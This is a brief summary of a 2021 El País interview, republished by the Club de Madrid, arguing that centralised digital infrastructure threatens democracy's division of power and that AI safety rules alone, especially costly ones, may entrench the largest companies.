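In 2021 El País published an interview about the concentration of digital power, a problem that would remain even if every AI system were safe. The Club de Madrid, an association of former heads of government, has republished the interview. The interviewee, who had worked on a manifesto with scholars from both sides of the Atlantic, argued that digital infrastructure and the capacity to control people's behaviour had become highly centralised. Democracy depends on dividing power among parliament, government, courts, the press, universities and civil society. The interviewee wanted the state back at the centre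 to make sure that these institutions could check one another. On this view, safety rules are not enough, and costly ones could even strengthen the largest companies if no others could afford to comply.
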